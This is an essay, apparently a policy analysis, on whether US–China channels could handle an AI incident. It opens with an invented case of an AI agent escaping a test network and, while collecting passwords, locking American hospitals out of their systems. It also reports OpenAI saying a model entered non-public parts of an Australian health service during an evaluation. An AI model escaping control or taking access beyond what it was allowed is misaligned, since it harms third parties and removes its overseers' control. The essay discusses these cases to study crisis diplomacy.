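In an invented case, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, escapes from a Chinese company's test network at 9 a.m. on a Sunday in Beijing. While collecting passwords to finish its task, it locks the staff of several dozen American hospitals out of their scheduling and payment systems. Nobody ordered this. Contact between the governments then takes as long as it did in 2001, when the American ambassador waited about 12 hours for a meeting and China's leaders did not settle on terms until the third day.

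Within an hour or two, American investigators trace the traffic to computers in China but can't tell whether a company, a criminal gang or the PLA controls them. American diplomats call the Foreign Ministry, but the weekend staff know nothing because the company is still trying to fix the problem before it has to tell a regulator. By mid-afternoon in Beijing, American television is reporting a Chinese attack on hospitals, and officials in Washington are discussing whether to disable the computers that run the agent. If they do, Beijing, which may not yet have heard of the agent, will see an American cyberattack on a Chinese company. The two governments don't talk properly until that evening, when each already has something to accuse the other of.

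In 2001 the delay worried the Americans for a day, but the plane was on the ground and its crew was safe. In the hypothetical, the damage continues while the other government is silent, and that government may be able to stop it. Washington needs to know whose agent it is, whether anybody is directing it, and how to shut it down. An engineer could explain how to shut it down without taking a position on blame. But sending a shutdown command would reveal who owned the agent, which Chinese officials might see as accepting blame.

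Chinese scholars have described the same danger. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and Tsinghua CISS makes the same point about cyber incidents that involve AI. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for a warning and no common understanding of how to respond.

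If an American company's AI agent had broken into Chinese hospitals by itself, Washington would have to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered it. In a milder case, OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect a plot. Chinese officials, who did not believe the American explanation of the embassy bombing, might find it harder still to believe that a program from the world's leading AI industry had broken into their hospitals without orders.

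War would be unlikely. Hospitals can disconnect their own systems without asking Beijing, and American agencies regularly see hostile traffic from Chinese computers without treating it as an act of war. A long dispute over intent, like the one after the embassy bombing, is more plausible. Even so, a channel modelled on the Defense Telephone Link would be far too slow. An AI incident channel would need engineers on duty at both ends who are allowed to speak, and a rule in each country that companies must report such escapes within hours, none of which the September texts provide for.

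### Does the crisis record carry over?

A pessimist would expect the AI incident channel to go unused when it mattered, like most of the others. Beijing also suspended work on climate and drugs after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so disputes over the island can also disrupt civilian cooperation. But a warning is easier to accept than a complaint, and an American official reporting a runaway American AI agent would be asking Beijing only to listen, as in the autumn of 2020, when the Chinese took the calls.

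An incident channel would rely on each power to warn the other about incidents involving its own AI agents, and it is doubtful that China would do so. The nearest precedent is the 2023 balloon, if one accepts Beijing's account that it was a weather airship blown off course. Such a channel is meant for reporting that kind of accident, yet no public account mentions a Chinese warning before the State Department complained.

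Which officials run the AI dialogue could matter as much as its rules. Beijing has repeatedly cancelled maritime safety talks because it lost little by doing so. It has more to lose from breaking off trade talks, and a tariff truce was still waiting for the presidents' next meeting, in Miami in mid-December. If the trade negotiators keep the AI dialogue, it may survive a dispute that would end military talks, but the frequent disputes over tariffs and chips could also disrupt it.

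Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. IAPS adds that the two governments can sustain talks on shared risks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. Beijing cancelled the MMCA's meetings even though they were yearly and narrow in scope. INCSEA's reviews had much the same form but lasted because both navies benefited. Such talks seem to last when both sides value them, and regular meetings do not create that value.

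So far the AI talks have not been regular either. The next session after Geneva came 28 months later, and November passed without an announcement about the exchange promised for that month. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable, but there has been little sign of that in the weeks since.

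Talks can be useful even if they later lapse. Players in the crisis simulations misread each other because they did not know what to ask. Officials who had agreed on what counts as an incident, and had practised reporting one, would still know how to do so after talks were suspended. The Tsinghua scholar proposes joint or parallel exercises of this kind, along with talks on terminology. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation could begin with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust may hinder even that.

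Others think AI is different because a loss of control would threaten both countries. Their positions at sea are lopsided, but each is exposed to AI accidents in either country. In the maritime disputes, Chinese specialists tend to want root causes settled first. On AI, the Tsinghua scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow areas where the risks are clearly shared, which is close to what Americans have been requesting at the maritime talks since 1998. This is the best sign that shared risk changes Chinese attitudes, but she is an academic, and China left Austin's call unanswered even though some Chinese academics favoured hotlines.

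Shared danger also produces restraint only when both sides feel it, and to roughly the same degree. In 2020 only Beijing was frightened. Beijing again sounds more worried about AI, at least in public, since Xi stresses human control and Trump plays down the risk. Some of Xi's emphasis may be tactical, because the side that is behind has less to lose from caution. The fear of losing control also competes with the fear of losing the race, which Bessent has put first. An accident serious enough to frighten both governments might change this, but it might equally start an argument over whose fault it was, as the hypothetical suggests.

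Sceptics of informal restraint argue that only written limits with verification will work. They are right about a cap on AI training, because neither government could otherwise know whether the other was keeping it. Their argument is weaker for model releases, which are public and which each side can test for itself. Their remedy would not work for autonomous weapons, because no inspector can confirm that software will not be given the authority to fire next year.

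Written agreements have not prevented disagreement either, as the two countries' quarrels over the Taiwan communiqués show. The US–Soviet INCSEA agreement lasted for decades without inspectors or penalties, and the median line in the Taiwan Strait lasted for decades without a signed agreement. Verification would add something that none of these had. But the two governments have not yet settled who will answer the phone in a crisis, and verifying limits on AI training would require each to let foreign inspectors, or devices that both sides trusted, into the data centres it relies on to keep or gain a lead.
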